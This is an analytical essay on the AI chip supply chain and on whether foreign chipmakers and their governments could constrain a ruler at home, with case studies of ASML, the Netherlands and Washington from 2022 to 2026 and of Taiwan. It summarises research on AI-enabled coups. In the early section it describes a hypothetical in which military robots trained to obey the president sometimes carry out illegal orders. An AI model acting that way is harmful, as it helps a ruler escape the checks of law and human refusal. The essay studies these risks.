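# Foreign workers in the AI supply chain and the governments they can constrain

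## The question and the supply chain behind it

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and no country makes those chips alone. American firms design most of them. A Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and chemicals. A Taiwanese company does most of the manufacturing, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor. The AI supply-chain workforce, meaning the people who design, make, install and maintain all this, lives under many governments. A government that wants to run its army, police or ministries on AI therefore needs the work of people who are not its citizens and have no duty to obey it.

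Political scientists have long held that a ruler's need for other people's work limits what he can do. It is an open question whether the foreigners who make chips limit him in the same way. Governments already use such dependence as interstate leverage, changing another government's conduct by threatening to withhold something. It is much less clear whether the same dependence could stop a domestic power grab, in which someone illegitimately takes or keeps power inside a country, either in a sudden coup or gradually while in office.

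### Why rulers need other people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known account of this need in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on people who accept their authority, obey them, and lend them skills, knowledge and material resources. Even the power to punish depends on police and soldiers who turn up for work. Writers in Sharp's tradition use the term "pillars of support" for the groups that supply these things, such as the army, the civil service and power station technicians. When enough people in a pillar stop cooperating, the ruler's orders are no longer carried out.

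Sharp had in mind subjects who withdraw their obedience. A chip engineer in Taiwan is subject only to Taiwan's government, but two items on Sharp's list, skills and material resources, can come from abroad. He was wary of relying on foreign help, and argued in *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993) that international pressure helps most when it supports a strong resistance at home.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from much the same premise, that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and a broad workforce, some of whom refuse. It argues that sufficiently capable AI could end this reliance by taking over their jobs, and that a leader could have the AI trained to obey him alone. The paper describes how this might happen without any announced plot. In a period of tension with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The president insists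 that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

The argument depends on AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues are explicit that systems in 2025 fell far short of this. Armies and ministries would also have to deploy the systems widely. But the check that would disappear, people's ability to refuse orders, is real. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, cites South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders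 refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

How quickly a power grab unfolds strongly affects whether people abroad could stop it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson separates military coups from executive ones. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees a military coup as a contest over expectations. The plotters seize a radio station, declare victory, and count on every unit concluding that the others have already gone along. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest do nothing. That contest can end within days, and a halt to chip deliveries would hardly affect it. In an executive coup, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists over several years, as in Venezuela, so foreign suppliers would have time to notice and act.

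Foreign workers in the supply chain might also have leverage, because the AI workforce in the coup argument runs on chips. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia processor that first shipped in 2022. They calculate that if AI matched the human brain in efficiency, this would run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand. A ruler who replaces clerks and soldiers with AI no longer has to persuade them, but he does have to buy the hardware. His exposure to a supply cut depends on how long his government's AI could keep running after it.

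Davidson and colleagues come closest to the foreign question in a footnote. They write that coup leaders might use AI to hold power indefinitely, but that external actors could prevent this if those leaders control only one state. They add that treaties of non-interference might themselves become permanent. Their claim is that outsiders could keep a regime from lasting forever, which is weaker than claiming that outsiders could stop the coup itself. Even this outside check could be temporary, because they think a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world, leaving no outside actors.

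### From chip design to data centre

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, told an audience in March 2026 that no country can produce even a moderately advanced chip on its own, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The United States has the largest share of the industry but still relies on Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and China.

The table follows the main stages in order. The headcounts are rounded totals for whole companies from around the start of 2025 (March 2025 for Shin-Etsu). They include sales and office staff, so they overstate the number of people whose absence would stop production.

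| Stage | Main country | Main firm and employees | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, 36,000 | AMD; Google and Amazon also design their own |
| Lithography | Netherlands | ASML, 44,000 | None for EUV machines; one (Nikon) for the older DUV immersion machines |
| Silicon wafers and chemicals | Japan | Shin-Etsu Chemical, 27,000 | Four other large wafer makers |
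| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC, 84,000 | Two at the leading edge (Samsung, Intel) |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK hynix, 32,000 in South Korea | Two (Samsung, Micron) |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, as above | Several, with about a tenth of the market between them |
| Data centres | United States | Amazon, 1.5 million, mostly in warehouses and delivery | Many, including Microsoft and Google |

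Counting firms is a crude way to measure how hard a supplier is to replace. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, the score of a market with one seller. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a single unit, scores 8,100, equivalent to about 1.2 firms. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 (2.4 firms), and cloud computing scores 1,410 (about seven). American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The chokepoints, stages with one or very few suppliers that nobody can replace quickly, are upstream of the companies the public knows.

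Akimitsu also points out that each upstream input is a small part of the final cost, so a supplier who doubles the price barely changes what the finished product costs. The danger is losing the input altogether, which is why the point matters for withholding.

Lithography shows how many companies one stage can involve. The machines project light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print smaller features. DUV immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former head of policy at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that EUV light is produced when a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Cymer, a San Diego subsidiary of the Dutch company ASML, builds the light source with the German laser-maker Trumpf.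 Another German firm, Zeiss, is the only maker of the mirrors. So a machine that counts as Dutch also needs workers in Germany and California, and a refusal in any of those places could stop its production. The American government also has leverage over ASML because the machine depends on work done in California.

The need for materials makes the supply chain dependent on more countries, including China. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese government-backed research institute RIETI, notes that China has imposed export controls on gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, all of which chipmakers need, though these controls had not yet directly reduced chip output.

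At the far end of the chain, by contrast, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. An American ruler would thus start with most of the world's installed compute inside his own borders.

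Where people work affects what they can withhold. Chip designers, wafer makers, and the staff of TSMC and SK hynix mostly work in their own companies' offices and plants. Some of those sites are overseas, but the bulk of TSMC's workforce is in Taiwan. A ruler elsewhere cannot arrest these people, and they can deny him only future shipments. ASML is different because it deploys engineers alongside its machines in customers' factories. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the EUV light source, a skill learned only through practice. Such engineers can stop servicing equipment that a customer has already paid for, as American engineers did in October 2022, when new US export rules led them to leave Chinese chip plants. But the local police can arrest them while they are there. Data-centre staff live and work where the computers are, which makes them a domestic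 pillar like any other.

### Four views of what the dependence does

The hopeful view is that foreign dependence checks rulers at home. Even if automation means a ruler no longer needs soldiers and officials, the ruler still needs chipmakers. Hardly anyone has argued this in print. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, comes nearest in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast. He says AI can replace the people whose loyalties used to protect democracy, so he wants legal authority over AI, and the means of enforcing it, to "reflect multiple political factions, multiple countries". He is discussing control over how AI systems behave, not the manufacture of chips. In the same interview he suggests that developers in freer countries could refuse to supply North Korea with powerful models for propaganda. A foreign supplier would then be withholding something because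 of how a regime treats its own people, which is the mechanism at issue. Shulman recognizes that this fails once anyone can download an advanced model, because every dictatorship then has it. Hardware is better suited to the purpose because chips can't be copied like files.

The literature on dependence between states is far larger. Akimitsu traces the idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country can turn lopsided trade into political power, and to Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described in 2019 how governments "weaponize" the central points of economic networks. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), who write about the legal side of the contest over chips, conclude that ASML gives Europe great leverage. Chatham House, the London institute, advises middle powers to specialise in one segment of the supply chain to gain similar leverage. In another interview with 80,000 Hours,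 the policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that countries able to build large data centres quickly could ask AI companies for equal access to their models in return.

Dylan is more doubtful, and he asked people who had been in the room. His interviews with former American and Dutch officials suggest that ASML on its own gave the Netherlands little leverage over Washington. He sets three conditions for a middle power:

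- It must control something the stronger country cannot easily replace.
- Losing that thing must hurt the stronger country more than withholding it hurts the middle power.
- The middle power must be able to withstand retaliation, at least for a while.

A domestic power grab makes the second condition harder to meet. A government in a dispute over export licences may well give way to avoid losing supplies. But a ruler who has overturned an election may face prison if he gives way, so he will put up with a great deal of economic damage first.

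Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds a political objection. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography, wafers and memory on which American technology depends, but the paper warns against using these supplies to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation. These writers discuss bargaining between governments and don't address the domestic case. None of them claims that leverage works *only* between states, and their silence is weak evidence for that claim.

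A darker possibility is that foreign supply frees rulers from depending on their own citizens. Davidson and colleagues provide half of this argument, and Forethought states it bluntly, saying that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. The other half, that sellers abroad may object less than soldiers at home, is plausible but goes beyond what either work claims. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, whereas an engineer in Taiwan who helped make a chip will probably never learn which ministry bought it. Gulf monarchies that already rely on foreign labour offer some evidence on whether outsiders are more obedient, but the parallel is loose because those workers live under the ruler's own police.

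This view and the hopeful one are partly compatible. By buying AI, a ruler can stop depending on citizens and start depending on foreigners. The two views differ on whether the foreigners would ever use that dependence to constrain him.

The last position is that none of this will stay true for long. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype was not yet commercially viable, but the think tank takes it as a sign that sustained pressure may speed up the development of domestic substitutes. Akimitsu's work on minerals also supports this position. Mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining, so the bottleneck comes from where people chose to build plants, which industrial policy can change. AI might bring these changes sooner, since Davidson and colleagues expect it eventually to automate research on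 hardware as well as software.

There is decent evidence that a country could not quickly end its dependence on ASML. The Japanese firm Canon has worked for years on the most frequently cited alternative to EUV, stamping patterns onto silicon, but has not succeeded because the stamps wear out. Much of what ASML's engineers know is also unwritten. Given China's prototype, it is reasonable to expect the dependence to end over a decade or more, but probably not in time for a ruler who needs chips next year.

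### Who decides to withhold

Discussions of "foreign workers" constraining a ruler conflate three parties that decide for different reasons. Workers can strike, resign or refuse an assignment. Firms can cancel orders, recall staff or stop sending parts and software. Supplier governments, whose law binds those workers and firms, can deny export licences and forbid their citizens to help. If a worker stays home because his government has banned the job, he is following the government's decision rather than making his own.

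Of the three, workers acting on their own conscience have the least precedent in this industry. Forethought proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would pledge to refuse certain uses of AI and back the pledge with boycotts. The coalition would be modeled on the Federation of American Scientists, which contributors to the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The proposal depends on these researchers being very valuable to their companies, and their salaries suggest that they are. But they work at AI laboratories, many of them in the United States, so they would be a domestic check on an American ruler. Nobody has shown that a technician at a memory-chip plant has comparable bargaining power, or would learn of an abuse in time to use it.

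It is hard for outsiders to tell a firm's decisions from a government's. Brookings describes a June 2026 case in which a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it extended the restriction to everyone, suspending the models until the government lifted the controls. Two governments can also claim authority over the same firm. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, so it may forbid a Dutch company from making a sale that the Dutch government would have allowed.

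We can ask the same questions about any case in which someone withheld supply, or could have but didn't. Who withheld it, and against which government? Were they responding to something the government did at home or abroad? An embargo after an invasion shows that suppliers can hurt a government, but it is poor evidence that they would do the same over a cancelled election. Did the workers, the firm or the supplier government make the decision? How fast did the cutoff take effect, given that a military coup can succeed in days while a leader dismantling the courts may take years? How did the government respond? It can back down, find another supplier, or carry on with the machines it has, but the shortage constrained the ruler only if it changed his conduct.

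## The Netherlands, ASML and Washington, 2022 to 2026

No company in the chip supply chain is harder to replace than ASML, so if any foreign government can use a supplier to constrain the US government, it should be the Dutch government. It has had several occasions to try since 2022. From 2022 to 2024, American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling certain machines to China. In January 2026, President Trump threatened the Netherlands and seven other countries with tariffs over Greenland. Since April 2026, Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the US government overrule Dutch decisions on what ASML sells and repairs.

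The Dutch kept supplying American customers throughout these disputes, so the disputes can show whether officials in Washington worried about a cut-off and whether that worry changed their decisions, but not what a cut-off would do.

### Weaponized interdependence and the reach of American law

Farrell and Newman call what governments do in such disputes weaponized interdependence. They argue that economic networks are lopsided because new users join the hub that already has the most users, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. This was a reply to an older view that trade makes both partners vulnerable and therefore cautious. A government can watch what passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and officials with the legal powers to act.

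One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In 2018 Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran against the EU's wishes, and SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks again. The threat of American penalties mattered more than the fact that SWIFT's head office was in Europe. ASML is in a similar position.

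The United States can restrict ASML's sales through two export rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, the seller of a foreign machine needs a licence from the Commerce Department if the manufacturer made it with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The rule applies only to certain destinations or recipients. In 2020 Washington used a version of it to stop plants abroad from making chips that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had designed.

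The other rule, called *de minimis*, usually places a foreign product under American controls only if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, typically 25 percent. The Commerce Department can lower that threshold to zero for particular goods, so that a single controlled part is enough.

Both rules let Washington forbid a sale but not force ASML to make one. A president facing a Dutch refusal to ship would have to respond some other way.

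### The negotiations over DUV machines

The Dutch had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the talks that began in 2022 concerned the older DUV immersion machines. Dylan gives a detailed account of them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and then asked its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose this on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too."

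President Biden raised the subject with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither side published. The Dutch rules followed in June and required a licence for machines that could align a new layer of circuitry with the layer below to within 1.50 nanometres. The rules covered ASML's three most advanced DUV models.

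Under the licence requirement, the Dutch government could still approve exports, and for some months it did. In September 2023 it allowed ASML to keep shipping through January 2024. ASML reportedly delivered 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

Washington went further in October 2023 by setting the *de minimis* threshold at zero for somewhat less precise machines bound for plants that make advanced chips. This brought two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, under American licensing, although the Dutch did not control them. Dutch members of parliament asked their government what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva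 za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters. In November Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, raised the surge in shipments with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for ASML's newer models.

Licensing for the older machines, the 1970i and 1980i, took longer to settle. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for them, and the United States stopped applying its rule. tportal describes this as the Netherlands taking over export supervision from Washington. It did so on American terms, because the Dutch regulation copied the relevant American wording on lithography. Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, said she had acted for Dutch security. Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure* reported that China's commerce ministry blamed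 American coercion.

In December 2024 the United States added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, but the rules still applied to ASML machines re-exported from other countries. In a little over two years, the Dutch had gone from controlling exports of no DUV machines to at least five models. They had gained some time and kept their own licensing office in charge, but Washington had obtained the restrictions it wanted.

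### Whether Washington feared a Dutch refusal

A record of each side's concessions doesn't explain why they made them. The Dutch may have agreed with the policy, or the Americans may have softened it for fear of losing ASML's cooperation. Dylan asked the former officials he interviewed about this during a few weeks of research. He chose ASML because it was the most favourable case he could find for a middle power. If control of ASML gave the Dutch little leverage over Washington, a country that controls a weaker chokepoint should have less.

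He first checked that the two governments wanted different things, because otherwise the Netherlands would have needed no persuading. He asked his interviewees whether it would have imposed the DUV controls on the same timeline without American pressure, coded their answers, and concluded that it would not have. Dutch policy on China had focused on reducing dependence on imports, and restricting exports was expensive. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and 70 percent of its DUV immersion sales that year came from China. One former American official told him that the Netherlands acted because the United States was "forcing them to".

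Some evidence suggests that the Dutch still had leverage. The October 2022 controls hurt American companies before they hurt ASML, and Lam Research, which makes etching equipment, was hit hardest. The Dutch had long complained that American etching and deposition tools helped Chinese plants make up for their lack of EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls, publicly described them as a down payment to show allies that the United States would bear some of the cost. After the January 2023 deal, the Dutch took five months to issue their rules and then allowed a surge of shipments. Washington did not assert its own jurisdiction until October 2023. Even that step may have suited the Dutch, who could tell Beijing they had no choice.

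Dylan finds most of this unconvincing. The Americans would not have restricted their own companies in October 2022 unless they expected to damage Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance, so the delay was planned. The Dutch revoked the generous licences soon after American officials learned of them. The Dutch government and ASML were not always working together, since the size of the shipments surprised ministers in The Hague too.

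The former American officials said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Some had worried that foreign companies would respond by designing American parts out of their products, which would weaken the rule in future. But the Biden administration held back mainly because it was committed to its alliances. None of the former officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation, and several now wished they had pushed harder.

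This result is striking because it concerns what decision-makers feared, rather than what an outside analyst thinks they should have feared. Still, officials looking back on their own restraint may prefer to remember acting out of loyalty to allies rather than fear of them. Loyalty is also hard to separate from dependence, since part of an ally's value is what it supplies. And if nobody in Washington could imagine the Dutch withholding ASML's machines, officials there never had to decide how to respond to such a threat. One interviewee said retaliation would have required "a Dutch level of risk acceptance" that the Dutch had never shown. The interviews are good evidence that the threat lacked credibility, but weaker evidence that it would have failed if the Dutch had made it in earnest.

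The study is also small and provisional. Dylan published it as a preview of a forthcoming paper and does not say how many interviews he conducted. All the American decisions he examines were made under President Biden, who had promised to repair alliances, so the views of Biden's officials may be a poor guide to how another president would respond.

### Why ASML's monopoly does not belong to the Dutch alone

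The history of EUV explains much of the Dutch government's caution. When Congress cut public funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. Tensions with Japan kept out ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon, while ASML gained a licence to manufacture the machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography maker with access to the American patents. ASML owes its monopoly partly to decisions made in Washington and California.

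ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. It has a light-source factory in San Diego and its largest research site outside Europe in Wilton, Connecticut, and its San Jose subsidiary develops the instruments that find defects on EUV-printed wafers. All these products contain chips designed with American software. Dylan argues that a Dutch embargo would be mutual destruction at best, since Washington could cut ASML off from its suppliers and then put pressure on Dutch banks or security as well.

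ASML meets his condition of being hard to replace. It does much worse on relative cost, because an embargo would immediately damage Europe's most valuable company, while American data centres could keep using the chips they have. The Netherlands would also struggle to withstand retaliation from the United States, which supplies ASML's light sources and much of Europe's defence.

The most direct American punishment would be to stop exporting light sources, but ASML could then not build EUV machines for anyone, including the plants in Taiwan that make Nvidia's processors. This would worsen the shortage that the Dutch had started. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States, meanwhile, would not affect most of those processors, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines it already owns. To slow the supply of AI chips to the US government, the Dutch government would have to refuse machines or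 servicing to TSMC, which had done nothing wrong.

### The Greenland dispute of January 2026

President Trump gave Europe a much better reason to consider retaliation. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from Denmark, the Netherlands and six other European countries, starting on 1 February. The rate would rise to 25 percent in June and stay there until the United States reached a deal to buy Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The Biden officials' main reason for restraint no longer applied, because a president was now using tariffs to demand territory from an ally.

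European governments discussed several replies. The EU already had a suspended list of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it could let take effect in February. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, for the first time. Some commentators proposed restricting ASML's exports to the United States.

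The Anti-Coercion Instrument could in principle provide the legal basis for that. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or one of its members. The EU may respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or export restrictions. But the process is slow. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case. A qualified majority of member governments must then agree that coercion has taken place, and the Commission must try negotiation before it imposes anything. The Dutch government could not have activated the instrument by itself.

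Trump withdrew the tariffs at Davos on 21 January, four days after announcing them. He had met there with Rutte, by then NATO's secretary general, and he said they had reached the framework of a future deal on Greenland and the Arctic.

Trump's retreat was perhaps a success for European leverage, but not for leverage through ASML. Neither the Dutch government nor the EU had threatened to withhold the company's machines or begun a procedure for doing so. Trump had several other reasons to retreat. American shares had fallen by about 2 percent the day before, and government bonds had also fallen. The European tariffs were only weeks away, members of his own party disliked the dispute, and Rutte had offered him something he could present as a gain. Withholding ASML's machines was arguably an implicit threat once Europeans began to mention the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but nobody has produced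 the evidence needed to credit it with the result, which is some sign that Trump or his advisers had chip machines in mind.

### The MATCH Act

The third dispute was again about China. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, has sponsors from both American parties. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate version would have Washington first negotiate comparable controls with its allies. The administration would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to determine whether the talks had succeeded. If they had failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict the foreign companies' equipment.

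The MATCH Act would change the bargaining that Dylan describes. Biden's officials could have used the foreign direct product rule but chose not to. Under the bill, Congress would take away much of that choice, so goodwill in the White House would protect the Dutch less. The bill would also cover almost all of ASML's DUV immersion machines, as well as repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants, where output would gradually fall without servicing.

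Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, objected to the bill early. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), his answers of 12 May to parliamentary questions, he wrote that the government opposes the bill's extraterritorial effect because each country is responsible for its own export controls. He added that European law requires officials to judge each licence application on its merits without singling out countries, whereas the bill would presume refusal for everything going to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In further answers on 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) noted that European law offers some protection against other countries' extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using it.

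He then went to Washington, where on 23 June he met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress, and told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to bring such concerns to Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. He asked for restraint and offered continued cooperation, and made no public threat to withhold anything from American customers.

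Accounts differ on when the Dutch rejected the bill. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported a formal rejection on 18 November. The statement in that story came from a foreign ministry spokesperson, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. Sjoerdsma told parliament on a Thursday that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, places his statement one day after the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers made a joint declaration during the Dutch minister's visit to Beijing. That visit was under way on 25 November, so Sjoerdsma's rejection dates from Thursday, 26 November 2026. It had no legal effect on the bill and repeated an objection that was at least six months old.

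The Dutch government also began preparing for the Match Act to become law. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands would not accept extraterritorial enforcement and that the EU should quickly look for ways to protect itself, as Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reported. If the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage. It would also consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited by the Global Times. On 30 November he discussed possible measures with other EU trade ministers but refused to say what they were. He said large member states and the EU's trade commissioner supported him, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act*.

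A committee of the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that transatlantic interdependence is nowhere more evident than in semiconductors. The committee followed this with an appeal to partnership rather than a threat to use the Dutch chokepoint.

The appeal came late. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. The act was still not law in early December 2026, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Metro reported that the vote was likely in mid-December.

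ASML did get one concession. Earlier versions would in practice have blocked its engineers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised text would allow this with American permission. Eastland calls this a small win for equipment makers and does not say who obtained it. Dutch lobbying may have helped, and so may pressure from other companies, since Japan's Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Washington would still make the decision, which is what the Dutch object to most.

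A scandal at Nvidia seems to have mattered more than anything the Dutch did, since ASML's importance to American chipmaking was the same before and after it. Bills to restrict chip technology had stalled for more than a year until questions about Nvidia's chief executive and export compliance won them support from lawmakers of both parties, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Sjoerdsma himself said the scandal had tipped the balance in the United States.

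ASML also has financial reasons to avoid a confrontation. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. These losses would be serious, but an embargo on American customers would add to them. Beijing could also put pressure on the company. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreigners who help to carry out another country's extraterritorial rules. ASML may therefore break Chinese law if it obeys Washington, though by November the minister had no impression that Beijing planned to retaliate against the Netherlands.

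### Whether any of this concerned American government at home

The Dutch wanted to protect ASML's sales and their own right to license them. In the dispute over Greenland, European governments wanted to protect Danish territory and avoid tariffs. None of these disputes was about how a president treats American courts, elections, protesters or officials. European governments never made the supply of ASML's machines conditional on that treatment, so the idea that a foreign supplier could restrain a domestic power grab remains untested in this case.

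The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument protects the choices of the EU and its members, so a president who cancelled an election but left European trade alone would not trigger it. The EU's export-control regulation is more promising because it allows a member state to require licences for additional goods on grounds of public security or human rights. It also has a separate provision for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression. A Dutch minister could try to justify a refusal on those grounds, but the argument would be much harder to make for a lithography machine than for spyware, because several companies and several years separate the machine from a police force's use of the chips it helps make.

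Governments' motives are harder to predict than the law. Biden's officials went easy on the Dutch because they valued the alliance, and a president who was dismantling democracy at home might value it much less. The Dutch would then lose the one form of influence they demonstrably had. European governments might also be readier to take risks, with less of an alliance to protect, but they would be confronting a more dangerous United States while still relying on American weapons, software and light sources. The Dutch were unwilling to risk ASML's American business to save a fifth of the company's sales, so they seem unlikely to risk it to protect another country's constitution.

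## Taiwan and the governments that buy its chips

Taiwan's government could directly stop the supply of processors that American data centres run on, which the Dutch could do only by cutting off TSMC. Taiwanese companies make over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. But Taiwan's main protector is the United States, and China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's leaders have mostly used the chip industry to keep American protection, which leaves them little room to use the industry against Washington.

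### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese call TSMC a "silicon shield". On this view, China would hesitate to invade because a war could destroy factories its own industry relies on, and the United States would have to intervene to save its chip supply, whatever its other calculations. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell 2023), a study by the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society, finds some basis for this argument, since over 90 percent of the chips China uses are imported or come from foreign companies. Supporters also point out that the United States has used force before to protect its access to oil.

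Others think the chip industry makes an invasion more likely. Chinese writers treat semiconductors as a source of national power, and China's difficulty in building its own industry makes Taiwan's more tempting. Diamond and colleagues doubt that an invader would gain much. The plants need highly skilled engineers to run them and technicians from American, Japanese and European equipment makers to maintain them. Customers might not trust a TSMC under Chinese control. It is also unclear whether Taiwan's senior researchers and executives, many of them trained in the United States, would stay and work under Chinese rule. If they left, they would be doing roughly what Sharp described, but to a conqueror rather than a foreign customer.

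The shield protects Taiwan only while other countries expect the chips to keep coming, so Taiwan can't easily use it as a threat. If Taiwan warned Washington that it might stop shipments, the United States would have a reason to move production sooner and less reason to risk a war for the island. Taiwan easily meets the first of Dylan's three conditions for a middle power, control of something hard to replace. It does worst on the third, the ability to withstand retaliation, because it has no formal alliance, unlike the Netherlands, which belongs to NATO and the EU. An American president could punish Taiwan without tariffs, by delaying arms sales or saying publicly that he might not defend it.

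This objection has limits, because abandoning Taiwan would endanger America's own chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes an American fear that the United States would be unable to fight a war over Taiwan because it would lack the chips its weapons use. Still, Taiwan has more to lose, because it would be risking its self-government, while the United States would be risking a terrible chip shortage.

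A power grab in Washington would probably make Taiwan more cautious about withholding chips. A president who had escaped the control of Congress and the courts could decide alone whether to defend the island, so Taiwan's leaders would have more reason to please him. If he abandoned Taiwan, they would have little to lose by stopping chip shipments, but a Chinese blockade might already have stopped those shipments by then.

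### The bargaining of 2025 and 2026

In late September 2025 Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that Washington wanted a 50-50 split in chipmaking with Taiwan. He suggested that Taiwan might receive "some kind of security guarantee" in exchange, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Taiwanese had hoped that their chips would serve as a "silicon shield" by securing American protection, but Lutnick was using that protection as leverage to bring chip plants to the United States.

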